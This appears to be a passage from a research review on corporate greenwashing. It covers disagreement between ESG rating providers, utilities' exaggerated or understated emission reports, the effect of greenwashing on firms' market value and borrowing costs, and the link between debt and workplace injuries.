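Another problem for studies that use the gap between disclosure and performance is that rating providers disagree about which companies are greenwashing. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki showed this using 2023 data for 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities. They measured performance by carbon emissions relative to revenue. For disclosure, they first used scores from CDP, which sends companies a climate questionnaire, and then repeated the analysis with environmental scores from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG).

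The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54, and even that overstates their similarity. Both subtract the same performance figure, so half of each gap is identical. If the two disclosure scores were unrelated to each other and to emissions, the gaps would still have a correlation of 0.5.

Changing the provider also changed which factors predicted greenwashing. With CDP's scores, the strongest predictor of a wide gap was membership of a leading national share index, such as Germany's DAX 40. Members' gaps were wider by 0.78. With LSEG's scores, the difference was 0.02, effectively zero. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki found that companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps with both providers' scores.

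This comparison didn't include debt or a measure of financial constraint, so we don't know whether Zhang's result would hold with a different ratings provider. But Fang and Liu's main result is only 8% of a standard deviation and is based on a single pair of ratings. If the choice of provider can make the strongest predictor in one study disappear, it could easily do the same to an effect this small.

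### Which comes first?

Greenwashing could also cause a shortage of money. *Greenwashing erodes resilience* (2026), a summary of research at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, identifies financing constraints as a main way that greenwashing harms manufacturers. Suppose ten firms exaggerate their environmental record, and lenders find out about five and stop lending to them. A researcher studying the firms a year later would find that the constrained ones had a history of greenwashing, although none of them had done it because they were short of money.

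The evidence from the 2012 credit policy is less open to this objection, because the government decided which industries to restrict, and individual firms' claims did not affect that decision. Xia and colleagues' comparison is more vulnerable, because a company that hid its penalties may have found it easier to borrow and so taken on more debt. Eckberg's results hardly changed when the analysis used each company's finances from the previous year, which makes it less likely that the accusations themselves affected its cash. But a company may greenwash for years before anyone accuses it, so this test doesn't settle the order of events.

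### A test for substitution

To show that firms replace environmental action with talk, a study would have to find that the same firms cut back on action and made more green claims after the same event left them short of money. It would need to measure pollution, or spending to control it, and separately measure talk, for example by counting green claims in firms' reports, advertisements and press releases. It would also need to pay particular attention to claims that official records contradict.

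Some of the necessary data already exist. Cohn and Deryugina found that when lending contracted in 2007, firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due went on to have more spills than similar firms. A researcher could count the green claims that both groups made before and after the crisis. If the indebted firms' claims increased by more, that would suggest they had substituted talk for action. No difference would suggest that the shortage of money had reduced action but not talk, and a fall in their claims would suggest that it had reduced both.

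Averages alone would not show that firms replace pollution control with advertising. If 100 firms lost access to credit, fifty might cut their spending on pollution control and say nothing about it, while the other fifty maintained their spending and advertised it more. Average spending would fall and average advertising would rise, even though no firm had replaced one with the other. The researcher would also have to check whether claims rose most at the firms that cut spending most.

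Some Chinese research distinguishes easy responses from demanding ones. Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Make every dollar count* summarises a study of how firms responded to tighter rules on green credit. The firms obtained more utility-model patents, which protect minor technical improvements and are fairly easy to get, but the number of invention patents, which require a real advance, stayed level. This looks like symbolic action, although some minor improvements do reduce pollution, and the more demanding innovation did not fall.

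The study of the 2012 credit policy combines the number of positive items each firm disclosed and the amount it invested in the environment into one ratio. Analysing these existing data separately would show whether the firms that lost bank credit cut their environmental investment while publicising their good deeds, or invested more but increased their publicity even faster.

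## Do low profits make firms boast or go quiet?

A firm can have low profits and still raise money easily, like the loss-making battery maker, or be profitable and struggle to raise it, like the cement maker. So the finding in *Going green or greenwashing* that financially constrained firms in China greenwash more may not hold for firms with weak earnings.

The best evidence on earnings comes from Kim and Lyon's study of American electric utilities. They found that lower profits were associated with understating environmental achievements in some states and exaggerating them in others, most likely because the utilities needed to please different audiences.

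### Checking claims against fuel records

In 1994 the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse-gas emissions. Joining brought publicity and better relations with regulators. The rules were loose. A utility could report on the whole company or a single project, and could measure a cut against its past emissions or against an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted.

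Kim and Lyon compared these reports with the utilities' actual emissions, which they estimated from fuel use. Utilities tell the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission how much coal, oil and gas they burn. An executive and an outside accountant must both certify the figures, and false ones can bring heavy penalties. Each fuel contains a known amount of carbon (coal has about 1.8 times as much as natural gas for the same heat). Carbon capture wasn't yet practical, so nearly all the carbon in the fuel went into the air.

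Their measure is the difference between the reported cut and the actual cut, as a percentage of the reported cut:

$$X = 100 \times \frac{R-A}{R}$$

*R* is the reported cut and *A* is the actual cut. Suppose a utility reports a cut of 100,000 tonnes. If it actually cut 80,000 tonnes, *X* is 20 and the utility exaggerated. If it cut 150,000 tonnes, *X* is −50 and the utility understated the cut, which is brownwashing. If its emissions rose by 50,000 tonnes, *A* is −50,000 and *X* is 150.

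This is a better measure than the usual gap between disclosure and performance scores because both figures are in tonnes, so a gap of zero means that the firm's report matched its emissions. With scores, a gap of zero only means that the firm is equally far above or below its peers on both.

The sample covers 54 investor-owned utilities that took part in the registry between 1995 and 2003, with 396 yearly observations. The average *X* was 2.5%, the median was 5.5%, and values near zero were the most common. But the standard deviation was 54 percentage points, so many utilities were far above or below the average.

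### Growing utilities exaggerated

The results fit the argument that growing firms exaggerate to help win permits, which American utilities need under the Clean Air Act each time they build or modify a power station. A utility's *X* was about 2.4 points higher in a year when its electricity output grew by 10% than in a year without growth. This is a small effect, since *X* typically varies by 54 points. (The study describes some of its coefficients as the effect of 1% growth, but it records growth as a fraction, so they describe a doubling of output.)

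Outside scrutiny weakened the link between growth and exaggeration. Kim and Lyon found this with all three of their measures of scrutiny: the environmental voting records of a state's members of Congress, membership of the Sierra Club (a large environmental group), and official enforcement against polluters. Growth of 10% would raise *X* by 6.3 points in a state with no Sierra Club members, but by only 2.3 points in a state with the average membership of 1.7 per thousand people.

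However, growth can raise *X* without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a utility truthfully reports that a more efficient turbine saved 100,000 tonnes, but its total emissions rise because it has more customers. The report would look like an exaggeration because *A* covers the whole company. Kim and Lyon allowed for changes in emissions, and found no significant difference between utilities that reported on projects and those that reported on the whole company. The results on scrutiny also count against this explanation, because extra customers should raise emissions regardless of how many local people belong to the Sierra Club.

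### Low profits worked in both directions

In a regulated state, officials set electricity prices so that a utility earns a fair return on its investment, which protects its shareholders. During the study period, some states removed this protection by introducing competition, and 22 of the 54 utilities operated in at least one of those states. Kim and Lyon predicted that shareholders of utilities in these states would watch costs more closely, so the utilities would play down their environmental spending.

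*X* was 13 to 29 points lower under deregulation, depending on the calculation, a much larger effect than that of growth. Other research that Kim and Lyon cite found that deregulation also led utilities to invest less in expensive pollution control. Competition may therefore have led utilities to do less about pollution as well as say less about it.

The effect of profit depended on whether the state was regulated or deregulated. The average utility earned $166 million a year. If that profit fell to zero, the estimates imply that *X* would fall by about 2.6 points in a deregulated state but rise by about 1.8 points in a regulated one. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of the research, reports that low-profit utilities in regulated states moved significantly towards exaggerating their progress and were not more likely to understate it.

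One explanation, which Lyon gives in the University of Michigan summary, is that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." On this account, an unprofitable utility in a regulated state wants to look green to officials because it needs them to approve higher prices. In a deregulated state, it needs to keep its shareholders happy instead.

These results contradict the simple claim that struggling firms greenwash, because the same fall in profit went with exaggeration in one setting and understatement in another. They also make it less likely that utilities reported fewer environmental projects because they had cut the staff who documented them to save money. If that were the reason, low profits should have led to understatement in regulated states too.

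The evidence is weaker for understatement in deregulated states than for exaggeration in regulated ones. The effect of profit differs between the two kinds of state at the 5% significance level, but the standard errors imply that the effect in deregulated states alone is not significant. The estimated size of that effect also depends heavily on the calculation. A $100 million fall in profit lowers *X* by under 2 points in the main calculation, but by about 12 points in a state with average Sierra Club membership when the calculation lets the effect vary with membership. Scrutiny seemed to reduce understatement by low-profit utilities, but less reliably than it reduced exaggeration by growing ones.

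A fall in *X* isn't always brownwashing. A utility whose *X* falls from 20 to 7 has become more honest. Deregulation also led some utilities to sell power stations. The seller then burns less fuel, so its emissions drop, and if it doesn't report this as a cut, it appears to be brownwashing. Kim and Lyon allowed for changes in output and emissions, but this may not remove the problem entirely. Their full model explains less than a fifth of the variation in *X*, so most of the inaccuracy in utilities' reports had other causes.

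The study may also miss a good deal of brownwashing, because it includes only utilities that joined the registry, and a utility that cuts its emissions and reports nothing is also understating its record. In earlier work, Kim and Lyon found that participants as a group reported cuts while their emissions rose, and that utilities outside the registry reduced theirs.

### What do investors want to hear?

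The prediction that unprofitable firms will understate their green efforts assumes that shareholders regard environmental spending as waste. Some evidence supports this. For example, Jacobs and colleagues found that share prices fell after voluntary emission cuts. But Kim and Cheng point out in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* that the same research found that share prices rose when firms were certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Many other green announcements had no clear effect.

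Investors' tastes may also have changed since 2003. In the model of Cartellier and colleagues, companies put more effort into greenwashing when investors care more about the environment, which gives an unprofitable firm with such investors a reason to boast. This could help explain why the findings on American utilities differ from those of the Chinese studies, in which firms short of credit often greenwashed more. Chinese regulators had told banks to favour cleaner borrowers, so firms that needed credit may have had a similar reason to boast.

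Competition also seems to have different effects in different places. It was associated with understatement among American utilities, but *Going green or greenwashing* reports that Chinese firms in highly competitive markets were especially prone to greenwash. A firm that competes for customers or loans by looking green will behave differently from one that competes for shareholders by keeping costs down.

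Firms can also choose to report more on less important topics. Kim and Cheng studied American firms listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq from 2003 to 2016. They used standards from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board to sort environmental disclosures by whether the topic was likely to affect the finances of firms in that industry. Firms with poor environmental records devoted a larger share of their disclosures to topics with little financial importance. In particular, they published more on obscure topics and made a greater number of general commitments with no link to results.

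For example, the cement maker might write at length about office recycling, and even admit that its recycling was poor, but say little about its kiln's emissions, which could one day cost it a lot in carbon taxes. Such a report looks candid, and campaigners would find it hard to attack as greenwashing, but it tells investors little about the firm's most expensive problem. The study compares firms by their environmental records, not their profits, so it doesn't show that unprofitable firms do this more.

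### Falling short of an environmental benchmark

Some of the newest evidence on struggling firms concerns weak environmental performance rather than low profits. Saïdane and Ben Abdallah (2026), in *Legal Constraint*, summarise their study with Yuxin Su, which covered 6,944 firms in 15 countries between 2009 and 2023. They assume that a firm judges its environmental performance against a benchmark, such as its own past record or the rest of its industry. Firms that fell just short of the benchmark were the most likely to embellish their performance.

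The study draws on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and will take risks to avoid a loss. That would explain why firms below a benchmark exaggerate, but not why those just below it exaggerate most. A likely reason is that they only need to exaggerate a little to reach it. If the rest of the industry has cut emissions by 10%, a firm that has cut them by 9% can appear to match that by choosing a flattering starting year, while a firm that has cut them by 1% would have to exaggerate much more.

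Saïdane and Ben Abdallah conclude that strict regulation and benchmarks that outsiders can verify reduce greenwashing. Firms that set their own criteria continue to misrepresent their performance. This makes sense if narrowly missing a target tempts firms to greenwash, because a firm that chooses its own target can also redefine it.

None of this shows that unprofitable firms greenwash. An oil company can earn record profits while missing its emissions target, and a solar company can beat its target while losing money. Low profits would matter only if they stopped a firm from paying to reach its target or made it more willing to lie about missing it. Researchers could test this by comparing profitable and unprofitable firms that missed the same target by the same amount.

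Saïdane and Ben Abdallah mention smaller companies' limited financial resources when they explain why these companies greenwash more. Smaller companies also attract less media attention, and either could be the reason. Only the lack of resources would support the idea that a shortage of money encourages greenwashing.

### Falling short of a profit target

Arora and Dharwadkar (2011), in *Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)*, apply the idea of a benchmark to a firm's business results. The key factor in their theory is the firm's satisfaction with its performance relative to its peers. A firm with a 5% return may be disappointed if its rivals earn 8%, while a firm with a 3% return may be content if its rivals earn 1%.

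In one study, firms that beat their performance target had less misconduct, such as breaking environmental regulations. Firms with more spare resources did more good works, such as philanthropy and sustainable practices. Missing a target therefore seems to make a firm more likely to break the rules, and a lack of spare resources seems to make it less generous.

Arora and Dharwadkar found that closer oversight by owners and directors discouraged both misconduct and good works. The effect on good works was stronger at firms with little slack or disappointing results. This supports part of Kim and Lyon's argument, because owners do seem to tolerate less discretionary spending when a firm is doing badly. The findings also suggest that managers of firms with disappointing results have a reason to hide green spending from shareholders and violations from everyone else. But the study measured conduct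 rather than claims, so it doesn't show that managers hide either.

### Do firms that manage their earnings also greenwash?

A firm with disappointing profits can also try to make the profits themselves look better, because profit depends partly on judgement. For example, a firm may record a sale before the customer has paid, or decide how much of an unpaid bill it expects to recover. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash flow "accruals". Researchers estimate how large a firm's accruals should be, given its sales and equipment, and treat a large unexplained amount as a possible sign that managers adjusted the figures.

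In *Two Essays on Corporate Greenwashing and Financial Reporting Quality*, Qiu (2026) applied this method to 21,904 yearly observations of listed American firms from 2003 to 2024. Firms with a wider gap between disclosure and performance had slightly larger unexplained accruals. These accruals averaged 6.0% of assets, and a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a level of about 6.2% or 6.3%.

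About a third of the observations come from loss-making firms. These firms had larger unexplained accruals, but the link between accruals and greenwashing was no stronger among them. If losses led firms to make both their accounts and their environmental record look better than they were, we would expect a stronger link. Loss-making firms may still greenwash more, because Qiu tested whether losses changed the link, not whether they widened the greenwashing gap.

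Even the basic link is hard to interpret, because the study treats unexplained accruals that lower profit the same as those that raise it. In the other essay of the thesis, Qiu finds that firms with wider gaps keep more cautious accounts, recording losses sooner than gains. A firm that promptly writes off a bad investment will show a large negative accrual, so some of what looks like manipulation may be caution.

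To test whether greenwashing causes earnings management, Qiu used each firm's greenwashing score from two years earlier to predict its current score. This method can't rule out that something lasting, such as dishonest managers, causes both. A standard validity check also casts doubt on the method (*p* = 0.023).

Qiu expected the link to be weaker among clients of the four largest accounting firms, but found it only among those clients. This may be because auditors check a company's accounts much more thoroughly than its environmental claims. The Sierra Club members and environmental regulators in the study of utilities cared about emissions, so they had more reason than auditors to notice false claims about emissions.

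### Which audience does the firm need?

These findings are easier to reconcile if firms adjust their claims to suit whoever they most need to please, including customers. Kim and Lyon note that some buyers will pay more for green products, while others expect them to work badly. Early hybrid cars, for example, had less power than ordinary ones. A carmaker might advertise low emissions to some buyers and only the engine's performance to others.

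A firm that needs both official approval and investors' money, such as the battery maker or a fast-growing AI developer, might promote its environmental record in a permit application while assuring shareholders that it spends very little on the environment. A researcher who read only the application or only the messages to shareholders would get the wrong idea of how the firm presents itself.

| Audience the firm most needs | What it wants to hear | Predicted distortion | Evidence |
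|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who grant permits or set prices | The firm is cutting pollution | Exaggeration | Growing utilities, and low-profit utilities in regulated states |
| Shareholders who see green spending as waste | The firm is keeping costs down | Understatement | Utilities in deregulated states, with weaker evidence on low profits |
| Investors or banks that favour green firms | The firm is green | Exaggeration | The model of Cartellier and colleagues, and some Chinese studies |
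| Investors who fear environmental costs | The firm has no expensive problems | More detail on unimportant topics and less on costly ones | Kim and Cheng, for firms with poor environmental records |
| Customers who prefer green products | The product is green | Exaggeration | Plausible, but the study of utilities found no clear effect of customers |
| Customers who distrust green products | The product works well | Understatement | Plausible, but little direct evidence |
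| Regulators and campaigners who check claims | The truth | Less distortion in either direction | Growing utilities, with weaker evidence for low-profit ones |

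## Does greenwashing help a firm raise money?

Exaggerating its environmental record helps a firm raise money only if financiers believe the claims. In China, companies that disclosed more than their performance justified had higher market values in the same year and lower ones two years later. Large American companies that did this persistently paid slightly more to borrow. Claims that are hard to fake seem to help more, though the evidence for this is also weaker than it looks.

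### A rise in market value, then a fall

In *Greenwashing's Dilemma*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2025) studied about 14,000 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2023. They measured greenwashing as the gap between Bloomberg's ESG disclosure score and a performance rating from the Chinese provider Huazheng. They compared each company's gap with its *Q*, the market value of its assets divided by their book value.

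When a company's gap was one unit wider, its *Q* was 0.086 higher in the same year, about 5% of the average of 1.72. But when the gap had been one unit wider two years earlier, *Q* was 0.064 lower, about 4% of the average. Both results held, but were smaller, when Li and colleagues used another provider's performance ratings.

The later fall came from the social and governance parts of the scores. A wider gap on the environment alone was associated with a *Q* 0.058 higher in the same year and still 0.039 higher two years later. Li and colleagues suggest that environmental claims take longer to check, so companies are less likely to be exposed. So for greenwashing in the strict sense, their data show a benefit that shrinks over two years, but no penalty.

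Li and colleagues attribute the initial rise to easier financing. They argue that an inflated ESG score attracts green funds and cheaper bank loans, and that investors then value the company more highly. Their evidence is poor. They measure financial constraint with an index that depends only on a company's size and age, and greenwashing can't change a company's age. The index is normally negative, and they drop the minus sign, so older companies count as more constrained. Hadlock and Pierce, who devised the index, found that older firms are usually less constrained.

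The sizes of the estimates don't support the financing explanation either. A one-unit increase in the gap lowered the index by 0.004, about 1% of its standard deviation. If easier financing explained part of the rise in *Q*, accounting for constraint should shrink the estimated effect of greenwashing, but the estimate grew slightly, from 0.086 to 0.091.

Li and colleagues partly attribute the later fall in *Q* to a loss of research staff, who may leave a company that prefers publicity to engineering. When the gap was one unit wider, research staff's share of all employees was 0.22 percentage points lower two years later. Their estimates imply that this would lower *Q* by about 0.003, less than a twentieth of the fall.

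The pattern could also arise without anyone being fooled. Suppose a company has an unusually good year, its share price jumps, and it spends some of the money on a thorough sustainability report. Two years later its share price is back to normal. The data would show a wide gap followed by a falling *Q*, even if no investor had read the report.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of reverse causation by predicting each company's gap from the average gap of other companies in the same industry and province. The estimated rise in *Q* then quadrupled, to 0.366. Such a large change suggests the method picked up something other than the effect of greenwashing. A boom in one province's solar industry, for example, could raise every local producer's share price and give them all more to publicise.

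One result does fit the financing explanation. The initial rise was nearly twice as large at private companies (0.115) as at state-owned ones (0.062), and private companies probably have more trouble borrowing from Chinese banks. But a higher market value helps a company finance itself only if it sells shares or uses them as payment or collateral, and the study doesn't record whether these companies did.

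### What lenders charge

Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Talk, Costly Walk*, looked at the cost of borrowing for 411 companies in the S&P 500 between 2014 and 2023. They also used the gap between disclosure and performance, and asked whether lenders respond to a company's lasting reputation or to what it did lately. To separate the two, they split each company's gap into its average over the whole period and its deviation from that average in a given year:

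$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_i + \beta_W\,(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i) + \text{controls} + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the cost of debt for company *i* in year *t*, *x* is its gap and the barred *x* is its average gap. The last two terms cover other differences between companies or years. If a company's gap is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in three successive years, its average is 1 and its deviations are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The coefficient β*B* shows whether companies with a higher average gap pay more than other companies. β*W* shows whether the same company pays more after a year when its gap was above its own average.

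Companies with an average gap one unit wider paid 0.091 percentage points more for debt, or $910,000 a year on $1 billion. The typical after-tax cost of debt was about 2.5%. Yearly deviations from a company's own average made no significant difference (the estimate was −0.039). Taddeo and colleagues conclude that lenders treat greenwashing as a lasting trait of a company and overlook a bad year.

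A heavy polluter that reports its pollution honestly also has a wide gap between talk and performance, because a thorough report earns full marks whatever the company emits, as Olaf Weber, one of the researchers, explains in Smith School of Business' *The High Cost of Looking Green*. If lenders charge polluters more and never read sustainability reports, companies with wide gaps will still pay more to borrow, on average. Taddeo and colleagues say this gap matters beyond performance itself, but their calculations don't include performance separately, so they can't separate the two effects.

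Bad management could also cause both a wide gap and high borrowing costs. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of any differences between companies that stay the same, and there was no link between the two in that comparison.

The study might have found no effect because of how Bloomberg calculates the cost of debt. Bloomberg estimates it from government bond rates and the company's mix of short-term and long-term debt. Where Bloomberg has no market yields for a company, it adds a margin based on the company's credit rating, and it assumes the equivalent of BBB+ for unrated companies. Ratings change slowly, so for some companies the estimate could hardly change in response to one year of exaggeration, even if a bank responded to it.

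European evidence is consistent with the American averages. *Behind the green mirage* (2025) covers 1,276 listed firms from 2002 to 2022 and reports that high levels of greenwashing raised their cost of debt and credit risk.

Getting caught may cost a firm more than having a wide gap. Taddeo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Horobet and others, which found that environmental controversies significantly raised the cost of both debt and equity for technology and consumer-goods companies, especially when the companies had tried to obscure the harm they caused. Controversies are public, so financiers can notice them without special skill. But a controversy usually also reveals the harm itself and can lead to fines and lost customers, so we can't tell from the higher cost of capital how much financiers charge for the deception alone.

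### What makes a claim believable

Being seen as green can save a firm a lot of money. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) finds that greener and browner firms perceived similar costs of capital until 2016, but since then greener firms have perceived theirs to be about 1 percentage point lower on average. For a firm with $1 billion of capital, that difference is worth $10 million a year, which gives a brown firm a strong reason to pass itself off as green.

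Whether greenwashing helps a firm raise money depends on how much it costs to imitate a clean firm. Suppose a bank charges clean firms 7% and dirty firms 8%, so a firm with a $100 million loan saves $1 million a year if the bank believes it is clean. If any firm can publish a glossy environmental report for $50,000 a year, every firm will publish one, and the bank will learn nothing from the reports. If half the firms are clean, the bank will charge everybody about 7.5%. Each dirty firm will then pay about $500,000 a year less in interest than it would if the bank could tell the firms apart, and each clean firm will pay about $500,000 more.

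Suppose the bank asks firms to meet an emissions limit, checked by an inspector, that would cost a clean firm $500,000 a year and a dirty firm $1.5 million. The clean firms will meet it to save $1 million, and the dirty ones won't. A signal is credible when it costs a genuine firm less than the reward and a faker more than the reward. A signal that is expensive for everyone, such as a big advertising campaign, doesn't meet this test, because a rich polluter can afford it as easily as a rich clean firm can.

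Even a signal that usually separates clean firms from dirty ones can fail when firms are short of cash. If the cost of faking the signal is a penalty years later, a dirty firm that is short of cash may be impatient enough to fake it anyway. If faking instead costs $1.5 million up front, the same firm will be especially reluctant to pay. But up-front costs may also leave a clean firm with no cash unable to prove that it is clean.

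Sales of green products are plausibly a hard signal to fake, because customers have to buy the products. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* tests whether firms with green revenue, meaning income from activities such as renewable energy, energy efficiency and pollution prevention, find it easier to raise money. It uses data on 13,168 firms in 71 countries from 2014 to 2024.

The study infers financial constraint from how closely a firm's investment follows its cash flow. A firm that can raise money easily can invest in a good project even after a poor year, while a constrained firm has to wait until it has earned the cash. In the main results, based on 25,098 yearly observations, firms without green revenue invested about $9.90 more for every extra $100 of cash flow. Firms with green revenue invested about $7.00 more, which suggests that they depended less on their own cash.

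The difference was much larger among high emitters, meaning the quarter of firms in each industry with the highest emissions relative to their assets. The study's estimates imply these increases in investment for each extra $100 of cash flow:

| | No green revenue | Some green revenue |
|---|---|---|
| High emitters | $13.60 | $5.90 |
| Other firms | $8.60 | $7.30 |

The small difference among other firms could be due to chance. A difference mainly among high emitters makes sense if green revenue reassures financiers about a risk that mostly affects those firms, such as a future carbon tax. A steelmaker that already sells low-carbon steel has shown that it can make the product and find buyers. A software company has less need to show this about a green product because a carbon tax would affect it less.

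The measure is easier to fake than it sounds, though, because the calculations record only whether a firm has any green revenue. An oil company that earns 0.1% of its income from solar panels counts the same as a wind-turbine maker. The paper is also inconsistent about what it has tested. A footnote defines "signal" as a cue, not the costly signal of economic theory, but the conclusion calls green revenue a "costly and credible signal". The paper never measures how much it would cost a firm to fake green revenue.

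Firms that can raise money easily may also be better able to afford to develop green products, as Hong and colleagues' model would predict. The paper addresses this by predicting green revenue partly from how worried people in each country are about climate change. But bankers and investors in a worried country may also favour green firms, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of having green products to sell. One version of this test also gave a weaker result for the average firm.

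Evidence on lending partly supports the argument. Firms with green revenue were more likely to obtain a syndicated loan (one that several banks provide together), but their loans were smaller. The link with cash flow was also weak or absent among smaller firms, which usually have the most trouble raising money.

*Environmental Performance and Financial Constraints in Emerging Markets*, by Agyei-Boapeah, Ciftci and colleagues, reports a similar result from more than 8,500 yearly observations across 24 countries. Firms whose environmental performance was one standard deviation better had a measured financial constraint that was 26% lower. Cause and effect are again unclear. Better performance may attract financiers, but firms with more money can also pay for better performance.

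### Who believes it, and for how long?

The Chinese and American results can both be right, because shareholders and lenders make money in different ways. An investor who buys shares in a greenwashing company can profit by selling them before the truth comes out. A bank has to wait for repayment, and it earns only the agreed interest even if the company prospers. Greenwashing could therefore raise a company's share price and its borrowing costs at the same time.

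In the Chinese data, greenwashing went with a larger immediate rise in *Q* at companies where institutions owned more of the shares, even though we might expect professional investors to recognize it. Some funds may rely on ESG scores because their rules require it, and others may buy a company whose claims they doubt because they expect those funds to buy it.

Timing also matters. Li and colleagues looked at the same year and two years later, while the American penalty appears only in averages over up to a decade. A new company has no such record for lenders to examine, so it may get away with exaggeration that would cost an established company money. A bad reputation may last a long time. According to the Smith School article, even genuine improvements don't bring a quick recovery.

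However, *Artificial Intelligence-Based ESG Greenwashing Detection*, by Sari, Sholihin and colleagues, cites a 2021 study by Neumann in which start-ups that greenwashed performed worse afterwards, while those that publicised real green achievements did slightly better. Sari and colleagues also found an association between greenwashing and worse financial performance in their own small sample of Indonesian companies, though they note that earlier studies found positive, negative and negligible effects.

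The chance of detection should matter too, but the evidence is confusing. Li and colleagues conclude that outside scrutiny makes the later fall in *Q* worse, but their figures show the opposite. The fall nearly disappears at companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's widely used reporting standards and at clients of the four largest accounting firms. High disclosure scores at these companies may reflect careful reporting more often than exaggeration, which would leave little to expose.

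A low chance of detection also doesn't guarantee that financiers will believe a claim. Taddeo and colleagues cite research on American bonds in which the extra cost of greenwashing was greatest for companies that outsiders knew little about. Bond investors who can't check a company's claims may protect themselves by charging more, so an honest company that is hard to check might pay the same premium.

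None of these studies has data on financiers reading a claim and deciding whether to provide money. They also offer little evidence about firms that can't raise money at all. Taddeo and colleagues chose companies that were in the S&P 500 in 2023, which leaves out any that had failed or shrunk before then. A small manufacturer might get its only loan by exaggerating, or lose it by being caught, but neither would affect the average borrowing costs of America's largest companies.

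### Is a later penalty worth accepting?

The earlier examples of the battery maker and the cement maker show why the answer depends on whether a firm has other ways to raise money. Both examples generously assume that the studies' estimates are true effects.

The battery maker has $1 billion of assets and a market value of $4 billion, and it wants to sell $300 million of new shares. If greenwashing raises its *Q* by 0.086, its market value rises by $86 million and it can sell a slightly smaller stake for the same money, which saves its existing owners about $6 million. If its *Q* is 0.064 lower two years later, and stays there, those owners lose about $60 million. Since the company could have raised the $300 million anyway, greenwashing leaves them worse off. It may still benefit a manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price.

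The cement maker's cleaner kiln would return 10% a year, but lenders want 14%. Suppose the company owes $600 million and flattering claims persuade a bank to lend it another $50 million at 8%. Ignoring tax, the kiln now earns $1 million a year more than the interest on the loan. If the company's reputation later raises the cost of its existing debt by 0.091 percentage points, it pays about $550,000 a year more, which still leaves it with a gain of about $450,000. At 9%, the kiln would earn only $500,000 a year more than the interest, and the company would lose slightly.

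A firm that can't otherwise get money for a good project may rationally greenwash if the later penalty is only a slightly higher interest rate. If lenders would instead refuse to renew its loans, the firm has more to lose than a rich one. A firm close to bankruptcy may accept even that risk, because later penalties deter it less.

How the firm spends the money also affects whether it faces the penalty. If the cement maker buys the kiln, its claims may be true by the time anyone checks them. But if it spends the loan on wages and overdue repairs, its emissions will stay the same and it will have more debt, and it still won't be able to support its claims.

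## Do firms short of money also cut safety?

A firm's record on pollution doesn't necessarily show how it treats safety. If the cement maker spends its loan on overdue repairs instead of a cleaner kiln, it will pollute as much as before, but its workers may be safer. Firms also have more reason to prevent injuries than pollution, because pollution mostly harms outsiders, while an injured worker stops producing, may sue, and can make other people reluctant to take the job.

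American firms tend to have more injuries when they have more debt or their cash flow falls. But injuries can also rise when business is good, because time spent on safety then means more lost production.

### Injuries at firms with more debt

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Employers have to log any injury that needs more than first aid. The sample covers 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, with about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. (Injuries have become less common since. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) reports 2.5 million nonfatal injuries in 2024, the fewest since 2003.)

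Injuries are a useful measure because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. This spending covers things like training, supervision and replacing steel hoisting cables with safer synthetic ones. Its benefits come slowly and are hard to prove, so a manager who needs to save money this year may cut it first. Inspectors visited fewer than 1.2% of American worksites in 2012, so they would have noticed few of these cuts.

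When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. At a plant with 1,000 workers, that would mean about two more injuries than the usual 41. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5% higher.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself at other times, and allowed for changes in its industry and state. This matters because heavy machinery is dangerous and also good collateral, so firms that use a lot of it might have more debt and more injuries without one causing the other. Injuries were related to debt in the previous two years but not to current or future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

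The results for cash are weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They also cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study had a small sample and counted violations, which a firm can avoid while still cutting the training and maintenance that prevent injuries.

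### Three changes in cash flow

Like the study of spills, Cohn and Wardlaw used the 2004 tax holiday and the 2007 credit crisis to get closer to cause and effect. They added a third test based on the oil price, which rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008 before falling again. Some oil producers also own businesses unrelated to oil. When oil is expensive, the parent has more money to spend on those businesses, while demand for their products needn't change.

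Injuries fell after firms gained cash and rose after they lost it. The tax holiday reduced injury rates by about 2.4% at firms with foreign profits, relative to similar firms without them. The crisis raised rates by about 2.8% at firms with a lot of debt falling due. Cohn and Wardlaw then estimated what would happen if a firm's cash flow changed by one standard deviation, or 14.6% of its assets:

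| Event | Estimated change in injury rate for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | 8.7% lower when cash flow rises |
| Credit crisis | 11.9% higher when cash flow falls |
| Oil price changes | 8.4% lower when cash flow rises |

These larger figures depend on rough assumptions, for example that firms could use all their foreign profits at home and that no firm could refinance any debt in 2008.

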